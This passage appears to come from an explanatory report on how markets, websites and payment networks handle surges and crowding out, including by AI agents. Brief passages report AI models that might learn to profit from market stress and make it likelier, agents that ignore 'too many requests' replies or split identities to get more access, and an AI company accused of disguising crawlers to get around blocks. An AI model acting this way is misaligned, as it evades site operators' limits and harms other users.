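| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

More than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading on time, and every company in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The only failures were late trades in options and futures. About 5,000 trades in options, which are contracts tied to share prices, went through after the halts had begun, and the exchanges cancelled them. CME staff had to stop futures trading manually, which took about a minute. Roughly 4,400 contracts traded in that time, and CME let those trades stand.

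Whether the halts calmed the market is less clear. The MWCB Working Group said they did, because prices were less volatile afterwards. In the order that made the thresholds permanent, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), the SEC called the evidence inconclusive. Prices are normally most volatile just after the market opens, and three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so prices might have settled just as quickly without the halts. The SEC did find that they caused no apparent harm.

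The World Federation of Exchanges, which represents the companies that run the circuit breakers, was more positive. Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* (2022) reports the federation's finding that share returns stabilised on average, and the federation itself announced that the halts had relieved pressure on the market. Optiver is a trading firm with less reason to defend circuit breakers. Its *Market-wide circuit breakers* also says they worked well, but criticises the lack of coordinated rules before the market opens, when much of the selling in March 2020 took place.

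### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

Suppose the index is down 6.5% and an investor needs to sell some shares this morning to repay a loan. If she sells now, she will get $2,000 less than if she waits for the market to steady, but if she waits and a halt stops her from selling, missing the repayment will cost her $10,000. She should sell now if she thinks the chance of a halt is above 20% (0.2 × $10,000 = $2,000). Her sale pushes the index slightly closer to the 7% fall that triggers a halt. That makes a halt more likely, so some other investors reach their own thresholds and sell too, which traders call the magnet effect.

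*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, prices were generally lower, and as they neared the threshold they swung more widely and trading surged. The effect accelerated close to the threshold. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the researchers then looked for the same pattern in S&P 500 futures transactions from 2013 to 2020. They measured how far the market was from its next halt at each moment, which let them include many days without a halt. The closer the market was to a halt, the more prices swung and the more likely a further drop became.

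Real markets are turbulent after a 6% fall whether or not a halt is near. Chen and colleagues could rerun their model without the circuit breaker, but nobody can do the same with a real morning of trading. The futures data are therefore weaker evidence than the model that a nearby halt causes the turbulence.

In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. It tripped on two of its first four days, and on the second of those days trading lasted less than half an hour. The government then abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts delayed price adjustment and increased volatility. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six and seven in the United States, which encouraged investors to rush to sell after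 the first halt, before the market closed for the day.

Different limits can also strengthen each other's pull on prices. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits (2020)* examined stocks that hit a daily price ceiling during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull towards the ceiling was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of a market-wide halt. The sample was small. Because the stocks were rising, fear of being unable to sell cannot be the whole explanation.

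The magnet effect is the claim that selling accelerates before a halt. The MWCB Working Group replied that it saw no such effect in March 2020, because the index kept falling after each halt and ended at levels unrelated to 7% or 13%. But the 7% halt could happen only once a day, so the 7% level had no reason to attract prices afterward. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy did see prices fall faster as they neared the threshold. On 16 March the market hit 7% in one second, too fast for the approaching halt to influence share trading. Only 18 March, when prices slid for two hours before the halt, offers much of a test, and a single day isn't enough evidence to decide the question. A better argument for the Working Group is 11 March, when the index fell 6.07% and then turned back.

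Stronger evidence against the magnet effect comes from Europe. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examines 3,271 short interruptions on two major trading venues. Trading slowed as prices approached the limit, and falling prices began to recover. This result and the evidence for a magnet effect may both be right. An interruption of a few minutes in one stock delays investors only briefly, and those who need cash can sell something else, which they cannot do when the whole market halts. If this explains the difference, the danger grows with the length and breadth of the halt, and is greatest at the 20% threshold, which closes the American market for the day and has never been reached.

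Short halts may also protect other stocks. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that suspending trading in a stock may do little for that stock but, in a falling market, helps stop trouble from spreading to others.

Hui Chen, first author of the modeling study, wants to change circuit breakers rather than abolish them. He told Vereckey that more volatile markets should have wider thresholds, and that regulators should look for direct signs that trading has broken down, since a large fall can be a sensible response to bad news. He saw no obvious signs of breakdown in March 2020 and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts, which also kept out people with ordinary reasons to trade. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a related remedy, basing halts on volatility instead of the size of the price fall.

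### The European rules

The EU's financial-markets directive, MiFID II, has applied since 2018 and addresses the same issues with more rules aimed at algorithms. A firm that trades by algorithm must set limits on its orders and be able to cancel all of them at once. Trading venues must reject orders beyond preset sizes and prices, and interrupt trading when a price moves sharply. They must also be able to slow the flow of orders when their systems are close to capacity, and to cap the number of orders a member sends for each trade it completes. This rule comes closer than any other in these cases to what the clinic needs.

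Europe has no common halt at 7%. Each venue sets its own thresholds and reports them to its national regulator, and some venues don't publish theirs. Clapham found no magnet effect with either published or secret thresholds, although secrecy should weaken the effect because traders can't rush to trade before a limit they don't know. The drawback of separate thresholds is that a share can stop trading on one venue and continue on another.

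On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's order limits blocked $255 billion of this but were much too high to stop the remaining $189 billion, which went to a trading algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. European shares briefly plunged, and British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

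### AI traders that act alike

The investor with the loan and her neighbours rush to sell because they fear the same halt, but AI traders might do so because they reason in the same way. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar models or data could take similar positions and amplify a shock by acting alike. It added that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make stress more likely. In February 2025 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, had similarly described AI agents converging on strategies that feed bubbles and crashes.

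Research by the Federal Reserve's own staff complicates these warnings about the future. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, 2025) tested language models in classic laboratory experiments on herding, in which each trader has some private information and can also see what others did. The models followed the crowd less than people do and relied more on their own information. They did herd when explicitly told to maximise profit, which is roughly what a trading firm would tell them. The experiment also gave each trader different private information. Thousands of agents that read the same news with the same model would have less reason to act differently, like the 50 copies of one model that nearly all chose the same road.

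Reed and colleagues report that the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026. They argue that existing financial stability tools address human failures, not those that emerge when agents interact. They also expect Britain to bring major AI providers under its regime for critical suppliers to finance by the same date, which would address the separate risk that one provider's failure causes every firm that depends on it to fail at once.

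Price bands and market-wide halts would still work against AI traders, because they respond to price moves whatever the cause. Whether a pause would change what happens next is less certain. Regulators introduced halts to give frightened people 15 minutes to gather information and think. A language model may need only seconds to do this, and a thousand copies of it could still be waiting to place the same sell order when the halt ends. The pause would then help only if someone who reasons differently used it to find the money to buy.

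### What a marketplace of personal agents lacks

Financial regulators can impose these duties partly because every order comes through a registered broker with money to lose. The clinic's patients send their agents directly to a public web page, with no intermediary to set limits or certify anything. Licensing 20,000 patients would be impractical. A developer that runs agents on its own servers could fill the broker's role by capping what each user's agent does, but no one fills that role when a patient runs a free program on a laptop.

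An exchange can enforce price bands without knowing who is selling, because they apply to everyone. Order limits do depend on identification, because a trader with accounts at ten brokers has ten limits, which is a legal form of identity splitting. After the flash crash, the SEC ordered the creation of a database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, to link orders across brokers. The agency has since cut back the information it collects on investors, according to WatersTechnology's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers in Case of Emergency*. The EU requires exchange members to mark algorithmic orders and identify the algorithm behind each one, but most websites have no such labels for agents.

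The markets also have a single number that everyone accepts as a sign of trouble. The clinic can detect overload by comparing requests per second with its capacity of 200, but it has no such measure for crowding out, because its server logs don't record patients who telephone at lunchtime and find no appointment. A ticket seller could measure how quickly seats sell, but a popular concert sells out fast whether the buyers are agents or people.

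Most of all, personal agents lack a regulator that can make competing platforms halt together. The LULD Plan's site lists 14 exchanges, and if one of them halted alone, its customers would trade on the others. The SEC approves one set of thresholds for all of them, which also prevents any exchange from choosing a moment or a level that hurts a rival's customers. Two ticket sites that agreed on a joint pause would have no such approval and might have to justify the agreement to a competition authority.

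The reopening auction needs none of this. After a halt, an exchange collects orders and then executes them together at one price, so being first brings little advantage, as in the draw for consulate appointments. If the clinic's site only paused for 15 minutes, all 20,000 agents would be waiting when it reopened, so it would need a draw then too.

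## Websites and APIs: rate limits and agent identity

The operator of a website or an API (an interface through which programs request data or actions) can limit requests without asking a regulator or coordinating with competitors. The standard rate-limiting method is the token bucket.

Each client has an imaginary bucket that holds up to b tokens. Every request uses one token, and new tokens arrive at r per second until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, the site rejects the request or makes it wait. A client that starts with a full bucket can therefore make at most b + rT requests in T seconds. If b is 10 and r is 0.1, the limit is 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 16 requests in the first minute. The stored tokens let a person open several pages at once and then read them, while the slow refill stops a program from continuing to request pages that quickly.

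Suppose a site gives this limit to 20,000 accounts but, like the clinic, can serve only 200 requests a second. In one minute the accounts can make 320,000 requests, or about 5,333 a second, without any of them exceeding its limit. About 200,000 of those requests could arrive in the first second, because 20,000 full buckets hold 200,000 tokens. After the stored tokens run out, the accounts can keep sending 2,000 requests a second (20,000 × 0.1), ten times what the site can serve. The limit caps each account's requests but not the total, which also depends on the number of accounts.

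### Equal shares of a fixed total

The site needs an overall cap to limit total requests. This can be one more token bucket, shared by everyone, that refills at 200 tokens a second. But if the site accepts every request while tokens last, an agent that sends ten times as many requests as another will get about ten times as many through, which gives agents a reason to send more.

Equal shares remove that reward. With 20,000 accounts and a capacity of 200 requests a second, each account gets one request every 100 seconds. The site also has to prevent everyone from using their share at the same moment, as happened at noon in the clinic example. A queue can spread those requests out.

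Many accounts will need less than an equal share. Network engineers often aim for max-min fairness, in which those accounts get what they need and the others divide the rest. Suppose half the accounts need only one request every 200 seconds. Together they use 50 requests a second, which leaves 150 for the other 10,000 accounts, or one every 67 seconds each. The right limit changes whenever people join, leave or need more, so an agent hard-coded to send one request every 100 seconds would be too slow on a quiet night and too fast if the number of patients doubled.

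### The "too many requests" reply

A web server answers each request with a three-digit code, such as 404 for a missing page. Code 429, which became a standard in 2012, means "too many requests". The server can include how long the client should wait before trying again. Under the standard, each site decides how to count requests and what to treat as one client.

A well-behaved agent waits when it receives a 429 ("Too Many Requests") response. If it gets another, it waits longer, typically doubling the delay each time. It should also add a random amount to the delay. If 20,000 agents receive a 429 at the same moment and each waits exactly one minute, they will all return in the same second. If each instead waits up to 100 seconds more, chosen at random, about 200 will arrive each second, which the site can serve.

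An agent that retries immediately responds to every refusal with another request. People do this too when they press "Reload", and *On the Evolution of End-to-end Congestion Control in the Internet* compares the extra traffic to an early failure of the internet. A 429 ("Too Many Requests") reply doesn't force an agent to wait, and an agent that ignores it may get an appointment ahead of agents that waited.

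### How the internet learned to slow down

In October 1986 the connection between two sites in Berkeley, a few hundred metres apart, slowed from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Computers break data into packets and resend any that seem to have been lost. Many packets were only delayed, so the network filled with unnecessary copies. As more traffic entered the network, less of it did anything useful. Floyd (2000) calls this congestion collapse in *Congestion Control Principles*, a document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards.

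The researcher Van Jacobson fixed the problem by changing TCP, the set of rules that most computers used to send data. Under his rules, a sender treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion, cuts its rate sharply, often by half, and then speeds up gradually. No central operator has to work out everyone's share. Floyd credits these rules with preventing further collapses. Including them in the operating system probably helped, because most people then followed them without having to choose.

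The incentive to cheat remained. Floyd worried that a software company might advertise a "faster TCP" that backed off less, and that its competitors would follow. A web browser could also get a larger share of bandwidth by opening several connections to the same site, a mild form of identity splitting. The web standard of the time recommended no more than two. Browsers later settled on about six, and in 2014 a revised standard dropped the number. The internet kept working because each connection still slowed down when packets were lost.

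In *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* (1999), Floyd and Fall argued that the internet had become too large to rely on every developer's cooperation. They wanted routers, the machines that forward packets, to identify heavy senders that did not slow down during congestion and to restrict those senders' bandwidth, so that developers would gain nothing by leaving out congestion control. The engineer John Nagle had already suggested in 1984 that failing to respond to a request to slow down should be grounds for disconnecting a computer.

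A simulation in Floyd's document, based on her work with Fall, shows the damage a sender can do if it never slows down. This sender shares a link with three TCP senders, and its packets must then cross a narrower link with only 9% of the shared link's capacity. Most of its packets are lost there after using up space on the shared link.

| Sent by the sender that never slows down | Delivered from that sender | Delivered from the three TCP senders | Total delivered |
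|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8 | 8.4 | 87.1 | 95.5 |
| 26.3 | 8.4 | 64.5 | 72.8 |
| 58.4 | 8.4 | 32.8 | 41.2 |
| 87.6 | 8.4 | 11.3 | 19.7 |
| 131.5 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 10.7 |

Beyond the first row, the fourth sender gains nothing by sending more, but the others lose almost everything. When Floyd and Fall made the router give each sender an equal share, the fourth sender could take only a quarter of the link, and the harm to the others nearly disappeared.

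Equal shares worked less well when several senders did not slow down. With three such senders and one TCP sender, the link delivered 35% of its maximum under heavy load, compared with 10% without equal shares. Floyd and Fall concluded that a very large number of small senders without congestion control could cause a collapse no matter how the router divided its capacity.

The same thing can happen on a website. Suppose a booking site's front server admits requests in equal shares, but each request then waits for an overloaded database until the agent gives up and tries again. The site works at full capacity to produce pages that nobody receives. To prevent this, the site has to reject excess requests before doing much work on them, and agents have to slow down when their requests are rejected.

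McCullough, Raghavan and Snoeren's *The Role of End-to-End Congestion Control in Networks with Fairness-Enforcing Routers* describes how network operators increasingly used routers to stop greedy senders from taking more than a fair share. Even without a legal duty, operators had good reason to do this because the congestion was on their own networks.

### How much traffic comes from AI

The best-documented case of overload from AI involves crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk, often to train AI models. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in 2025 that the bandwidth used to download images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, 2025).

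That growth left Wikimedia less spare capacity for sudden surges in public interest. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the site could handle. But many people also played a long video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, and for about an hour some of Wikimedia's connections were full and pages loaded slowly for some readers.

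Bots accounted for about 35% of Wikimedia's traffic but 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic. Wikimedia's slides attribute the difference to caching. The foundation keeps copies of popular pages in caching centres around the world, so most human readers can get a page without using the main data centres. Crawlers also request obscure pages that have no stored copy, and the main data centres have to serve those. If the two percentages measure traffic in similar ways, a bot's request is more than three times as likely as a person's to be among the most resource-intensive.

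A limit that counts every request equally therefore misses much of the load that requests put on a site. A token bucket can weight requests by load, deducting, say, one token for a stored page and ten for a page that the main data centre has to produce.

Automated traffic was still causing "unsustainable load" for Wikimedia in March 2026, according to *New global API rate limits* (Tweed, 2026). About a third of the requests to Wikimedia's APIs came from programs that did not identify themselves. The Wikimedia Foundation announced low limits for these anonymous requests, with higher limits for identified programs from April. It exempted bots approved by Wikipedia's volunteer editors, programs on its own hosting service and other clients it knew well. Tweed warned that a few very busy volunteer tools might still hit the limits.

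This encourages programs to identify themselves. But if every anonymous crawler gave its name and kept sending the same number of requests, Wikimedia would meet its goal of reducing unidentified traffic while its servers stayed just as busy. Wikimedia therefore also needs its limits on identified programs to reduce the load.

Wikimedia also sells high-volume access to companies. Khattar and Kostakis (2026) write in *Mining the commons* that charging Microsoft, Meta and Amazon looks like "overdue common sense" if the aim is to recover costs, though they see a larger problem in a few firms building private products from volunteers' work. Paid contracts suit a handful of large crawlers but would be cumbersome for 20,000 people whose agents each open a few pages.

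Estimates of how much web traffic is automated vary a lot. At an IETF meeting in July 2025, Mark Nottingham, an engineer at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, put traffic that came from neither people nor browsers at 30% (IETF, 2025). A year later, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) cited a Cloudflare figure of more than 50% for automated traffic. The two figures probably measure different things, because a program can operate an ordinary browser and look like a person.

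Personal agents seem to produce only a small part of this traffic so far. Cloudflare reported that AI requests prompted by a user's question or instruction grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, but that crawling for training remained far larger. One crawler that copies millions of pages will exceed almost any sensible per-client limit, but thousands of personal agents could cause the same overload with a few requests each, all within the limit.

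### How an agent signs a request

To limit a client, a site first has to recognise it. Programs normally give their name in a line of text called a User-Agent, but any program can claim to be any other. Sites therefore tend to block internet addresses. Nottingham (2026) points out in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* that this also blocks everyone else who uses the address, sometimes indefinitely, and that people blocked by mistake aren't told why or what to change.

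An IETF working group called Web Bot Auth is developing an alternative. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a three-step method in which agents sign their requests. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

1. The agent developer creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
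2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to compute a signature. The signature covers at least the name of the site it is visiting, the address of the public key and an expiry time.
3. The site fetches the public key from that address and uses it to check the signature. It can keep the key so that later checks are faster.

The site can then set a limit for that web address, much as it now does for an IP address. If the developer moves its agents to another hosting company, the agents keep the same identity.

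A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the message, not who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether it has permission to do what it asks. If a signature covers only the site's name, someone who intercepts it can reuse it for any page on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and an agent can reduce the risk by including the specific page in what it signs.

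The signature doesn't identify the user, which is the main limitation for a site that wants to give people equal shares. The group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, covers agents that act for people but excludes authenticating those people. Suppose one developer has 19,000 users, another has 1,000, and the site divides its 200 requests a second equally between the two signatures. Each of the larger developer's users gets one request every 190 seconds, compared with one every 10 seconds for each of the smaller developer's users.

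A site with logins can avoid this by basing the shares on accounts and using the signature only to identify the software. If one developer's agents keep ignoring 429 replies, the site's operator then knows whom to contact. A ticket seller could use signatures to learn why thousands of requests come from the same few servers, but the signatures would not prove that each request was made for a different fan.

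Signatures also suit large developers better than people who run a free agent program on their own laptops. Each person would need to publish a key, and Meunier and Major advise against keys that belong to one person because sites could use them to track that person.

A related proposal, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let an agent publish its purpose and expected request rate. An operator could use this to plan capacity but would still have to check the agent's actual rate. The working group aimed to finish its technical specifications by April 2026, but the signature protocol was still a draft in September.

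### Why splitting an identity still pays

The site described earlier gives each of 20,000 accounts one request every 100 seconds. If one user opens 99 extra accounts, that user controls 100 of 20,099 and can make almost one request a second. Everyone else's wait grows from 100 seconds to 100.5, which they are unlikely to notice. As with extra entries in the clinic's draw, the advantage disappears once everyone does the same.

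Signatures do not prevent identity splitting. Meunier and Major acknowledge that an agent can abandon one web address and set up another, and say the protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. The protocol ignores text after a question mark in the address, so an agent cannot create new identities by changing that text. But a developer can create many addresses on a domain that costs a few dollars a year.

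The site can make splitting requests across identities less useful by giving all unfamiliar clients a single shared limit. Suppose it reserves 180 requests a second for accounts and signatures it knows, and lets everyone else share the remaining 20. A thousand new identities then get no more than 20 requests a second between them. But honest newcomers share the same limit, so if a misbehaving agent sends 2,000 requests a second under various names, a newcomer's request has about a 1% chance of getting through.

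This was one of the objections raised at an IETF (2025) meeting in Montreal that November. Nottingham, who supports the work, said that reputations build over time and could leave a few established bots in control. Daniel Gillmor expected dishonest bots to keep evading detection, so the main effect might be a "fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper questioned whether a bot's identity was a good guide to its behavior.

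Gillmor also gave the example of Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, sending a bot to check what prices a shop shows anonymous customers. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices. A rule requiring identification to prevent overload would then make it harder to check on the shop.

Rescorla and Barnes want to keep the limits without revealing which bot is which. A bot would register with an organisation they call an anchor, which might check that it belongs to a real company or charge it $100. The anchor then gives the bot a digital endorsement. When the bot visits a site, it uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a valid endorsement without revealing the endorsement itself. The proof also contains a code specific to that site and period, so the bot can't use one endorsement to get two allowances. The site then issues a credential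 for a set number of requests.

The site's operator can tell which anchor approved a bot but not which bot it is, so it must give every bot from that anchor the same limit. This prevents the operator from singling out a competitor's agent, but also from using the system to ban a particular bot or review its past behaviour. If registration is easy, a bot can still split its identity by registering several times. Protection against splitting depends on how carefully the anchor checks applicants, but stricter checks exclude more people. Rescorla and Barnes describe the proposal as an early draft that has not yet had much security analysis.

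### Cloudflare as a gate for many sites

When a site uses Cloudflare, Cloudflare's servers receive visitors' requests first and can answer them from stored copies, pass them on or block them. Cloudflare says about a fifth of all websites use its network, so it sees patterns that no single site can. An agent that sends one request a minute to each of 10,000 sites looks harmless to each site, but Cloudflare may see 10,000 requests a minute.

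Cloudflare can also protect sites whose owners could not build such defences themselves. A small clinic, for example, could turn on a rate limit without knowing how to program one.

In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. It also began testing a system in which crawler operators pay for access and Cloudflare handles the payments. The following month it introduced a category for "signed agents", which developers had to apply to join. Some critics objected that developers should not need one company's approval for their agents to use the web.

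That August, Cloudflare also accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawlers to get around blocks, and removed it from its list of verified bots. Perplexity replied that fetching a page to answer a user's question is not crawling, and that Cloudflare had confused another company's traffic with Perplexity's. Whichever company was right, Cloudflare had made the accusation, judged it and imposed the penalty across its network. Amazon later sued Perplexity over whether a site may lawfully exclude a user's agent.

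Cloudflare tells critics that its customers decide which bots to admit and can change its settings. It also says that request signing is an open standard, so other companies can verify signatures and keep their own lists. This is a good answer for a newspaper that has chosen to block AI crawlers, but a weaker one for the many small sites that never change a default, because Cloudflare has in effect chosen for them. A mistaken entry on Cloudflare's list can also cut an agent off from thousands of sites at once, while a mistake by a single site affects only that site.

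Cloudflare also has commercial interests on both sides. It sells protection from bots, runs AI agents for developers on its own servers, and would benefit if crawlers paid through its system. Its customers' freedom to choose does not remove this conflict of interest, though the conflict does not show that Cloudflare treats anyone unfairly.

Nottingham describes a wider disagreement about whether better tools for blocking bots would give sites too much power. Some people see these tools as a justified response to heavy AI traffic, while others worry about users who rely on accessibility tools or agents to read the web. He notes that some bot operators are powerful too, and a small site has little say in how a large AI company crawls it.

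A bot-detection system shared by many sites is also a single point of failure. Cloudflare's system is designed partly to keep sites online during surges. On 18 November 2025, a file it relied on doubled in size after a database change. The software couldn't handle the larger file, and many of the sites behind Cloudflare showed error messages for about three hours. The outage did not involve an attacker.

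The IETF charter tells the working group to avoid "architectural bottlenecks", but an open protocol cannot prevent one if most sites leave the checking to the same company. The anonymous system could have a similar problem. Rescorla and Barnes expect that a large network serving many sites might act as its own anchor. The network then could not tell which registered bot was making a request, but it could still refuse to register a bot.

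Preventing overload does not require giving anyone the much larger power to decide which agents deserve access at all. Nottingham points out that a site can limit excessive traffic without knowing who sent it or whether it came from a person or a program. Cloudflare could enforce each site's cap and return an HTTP 429 error with a waiting time to anyone who exceeded their share, so developers would know what had gone wrong and how to fix it.

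## Payment networks: monitoring thresholds, reimbursement and cut-offs

A payment passes through several companies on its way to the seller, and any of them can stop it, whereas a website can turn away only the requests that reach its own servers.

### Who can stop a card payment

Suppose a fan's agent buys two concert tickets with her Visa card.

1. The ticket site sends the card details to a payment processor. Either company can reject the order, for example because it suspects that the card is stolen.
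2. The processor passes the request to the site's bank, which the industry calls the acquirer. This bank has a contract with the site, and if it ends the contract the site can no longer take cards through it.
3. Visa's network carries the request to the fan's bank, the issuer. Visa can block the payment, and it can also penalise or exclude a merchant or bank that breaks its rules.
4. The fan's bank approves or declines the payment, and its answer travels back along the same route. The money follows later.
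5. If the fan says afterwards that she never made the purchase or never got the tickets, her bank can dispute the payment and try to recover the money from the site's bank.

The ticket site sees only its own sales, and each bank sees only its own customers. Visa sees every payment on its network, but not those on Mastercard's.

### Visa's threshold for fraud and disputes

Under its Acquirer Monitoring Program, Visa divides each month's total fraud reports and disputes by the number of settled payments (Visa, 2025). It counts only payments made without the card present, such as online purchases.

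Visa cut the threshold for merchants in the United States, Canada, the EU and Asia-Pacific from 2.2% to 1.5% on 1 April 2026. The threshold applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month. Banks face lower thresholds, which cover all their merchants combined. The fees below come from a help page by the processor Checkout.com, *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*.

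| Who passes the threshold | Ratio | Fee for each fraud report or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant's bank, "above standard" | 0.5% to just under 0.7% | $4 |
| Merchant's bank, "excessive" | 0.7% or more | $8, for merchants at 0.5% or more |
| Merchant, "excessive" | 1.5% or more | $8 |

Visa waives the fees for a first breach in 12 months. PayPal's *Fall 2025 Release Guide* (2025) also lists a fine-free early-warning band for banks, between 0.4% and 0.5%.

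A shop with 100,000 online payments, 900 fraud reports and 700 disputes in a month has a ratio of 1,600 ÷ 100,000, or 1.6%. That ratio was acceptable in March 2026 but excessive in April, when the shop would owe $12,800 in fees if it had already breached the threshold within the year. The 1,600 cases may involve far fewer purchases, because a purchase with a stolen card can count as both a fraud report and a dispute. The shop can lower its ratio by quickly refunding unhappy customers through Visa's pre-dispute services, because Visa doesn't count disputes settled that way.

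A shop with 10,000 payments and 500 cases has a ratio of 5% but stays out of the programme because it has too few cases. Its bank's ratio still includes those cases, so the bank has a reason to act even though Visa does not.

The bank may even drop a merchant that is within the limit. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments with 50,000 cases, exactly 0.5%. One of its shops has 300,000 payments and 4,200 cases, or 1.4%. If the bank drops that shop, its own ratio falls to about 0.47% (45,800 ÷ 9.7 million) and the fees stop. The shop might not expect this because it doesn't know the ratios of its bank's other merchants, though Visa encourages merchants to ask.

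Personal agents could push an ordinary shop over the monitoring threshold. Suppose 1% of its sales to people end in a fraud report or dispute, but 3% of its sales to agents do, because agents sometimes buy the wrong thing. The shop's overall rate reaches 1.5% when agents make a quarter of the purchases. Refusing all agents would then be cheaper than identifying the ones that cause the problems.

But the ratio does nothing to prevent crowding out. If 100,000 agents buy all the tickets to a concert and their users are happy, the ticket site's ratio falls. One part of the programme is closer to a limit on volume. Criminals test guessed card numbers by sending huge numbers of payment requests, and Visa tells banks to keep merchants below 300,000 such requests a month or below 20% of all their requests. Declined requests count too, so Visa can detect the attack even when every guess fails.

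### Britain's rule for tricked bank transfers

Visa's fact sheet does not report whether the programme has reduced fraud. Britain has better evidence, but for bank transfers rather than card payments. Bank transfers usually have no equivalent of a card dispute, so a victim who pays a fraudster may be unable to recover the money. The industry calls this authorised push payment (APP) fraud, because the victim authorises the payment.

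Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required banks and other payment firms to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams for transfers within Britain. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, sets out the terms. Refunds are capped at £85,000 a claim, and the sending bank may deduct up to £100. It normally has five business days to pay, or 35 if it needs more information. It can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a clear warning, unless the customer's vulnerability made it hard to avoid the scam. The rule excludes international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts.

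According to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, the PSR originally planned a maximum of £415,000 and lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected. The lower figure still covers more than 95% of the money in eligible claims.

The biggest change was for receiving banks. Fraudsters collect money in "mule" accounts, which often belong to people they have recruited. Under an earlier voluntary code, the victim's bank generally paid the whole refund, even though the receiving bank is the one that can see payments arrive from many strangers and leave within minutes.

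Splitting reimbursement equally between two banks can discourage each from paying to prevent fraud. Suppose a new check would cost £6,000 and prevent £10,000 of fraud. It is worth buying, but each bank would save only £5,000, so neither has a financial reason to buy it alone. A victim's bank that used to refund everything now has less to gain from stopping a scam. Frontier Economics acknowledges that the rule could weaken incentives for such banks, though those it interviewed said the rule had sped up their plans.

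### What happened when the banks had to pay

Frontier Economics compared the period from April to December 2023 with the first year of the rule.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Money lost to scams | – | 21% lower, or £73 million a year |
| Scams per month | 23,300 | 20,400 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Banks' total refunds | – | about the same |
| Banks' other costs | – | £44–56 million a year higher |

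Banks refunded a larger share of a smaller sum, so the total refunded hardly changed. Subtracting the other costs from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million a year.

The PSR announced that losses had fallen by this amount "due to the policy". Its consultants, Frontier Economics, say they cannot be definitive about how much of the fall the rule caused, because it applied to every bank at once and left no unaffected banks for comparison. They point out that losses fell most at the banks with the highest fraud rates beforehand. This suggests the rule had an effect, but a bank that had an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved anyway.

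The interviews are more persuasive. One firm that had not signed the voluntary code said that the prospect of paying led its chief executive to review its fraud controls, and that its losses were around 50% below its forecast. A bank that had signed the code said that without the rule it would not have made major changes to its mule controls at that time.

Some fraud moved to international transfers, which the rule doesn't cover, and scams involving them rose by about 8,700 cases a year. Even if the rule caused all of that increase, the total number of scams still fell. It is too early to judge the rule's effect on investment scams, because victims can take 18 months to report one and the estimate of losses includes only scams reported within six months.

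The PSR (2026) reports that banks refunded £316 million in the rule's first 18 months, or 88% of the money in eligible claims. This share is higher than 65% because it excludes claims the banks judged ineligible. Banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had been careless, and the PSR sees no sign that the promise of a refund has made people less cautious. But the share of all losses refunded ranged from 21% at one firm to 94% at another, partly because firms record claims differently and partly because some are stricter. The PSR plans to make the treatment of claims more consistent, and Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) says that a formal consultation is due in December 2026.

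### The honest payments that banks delayed

Nobody knows how many genuine payments the banks held up to achieve this. Frontier Economics asked, but the banks gave it no comparable figures on how often they hold payments or how many of those turn out to be genuine. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Other firms worried about business customers, whose staff can go unpaid when a payment is held. One customer lost access to online banking after a £13 purchase, though this may have been an isolated case.

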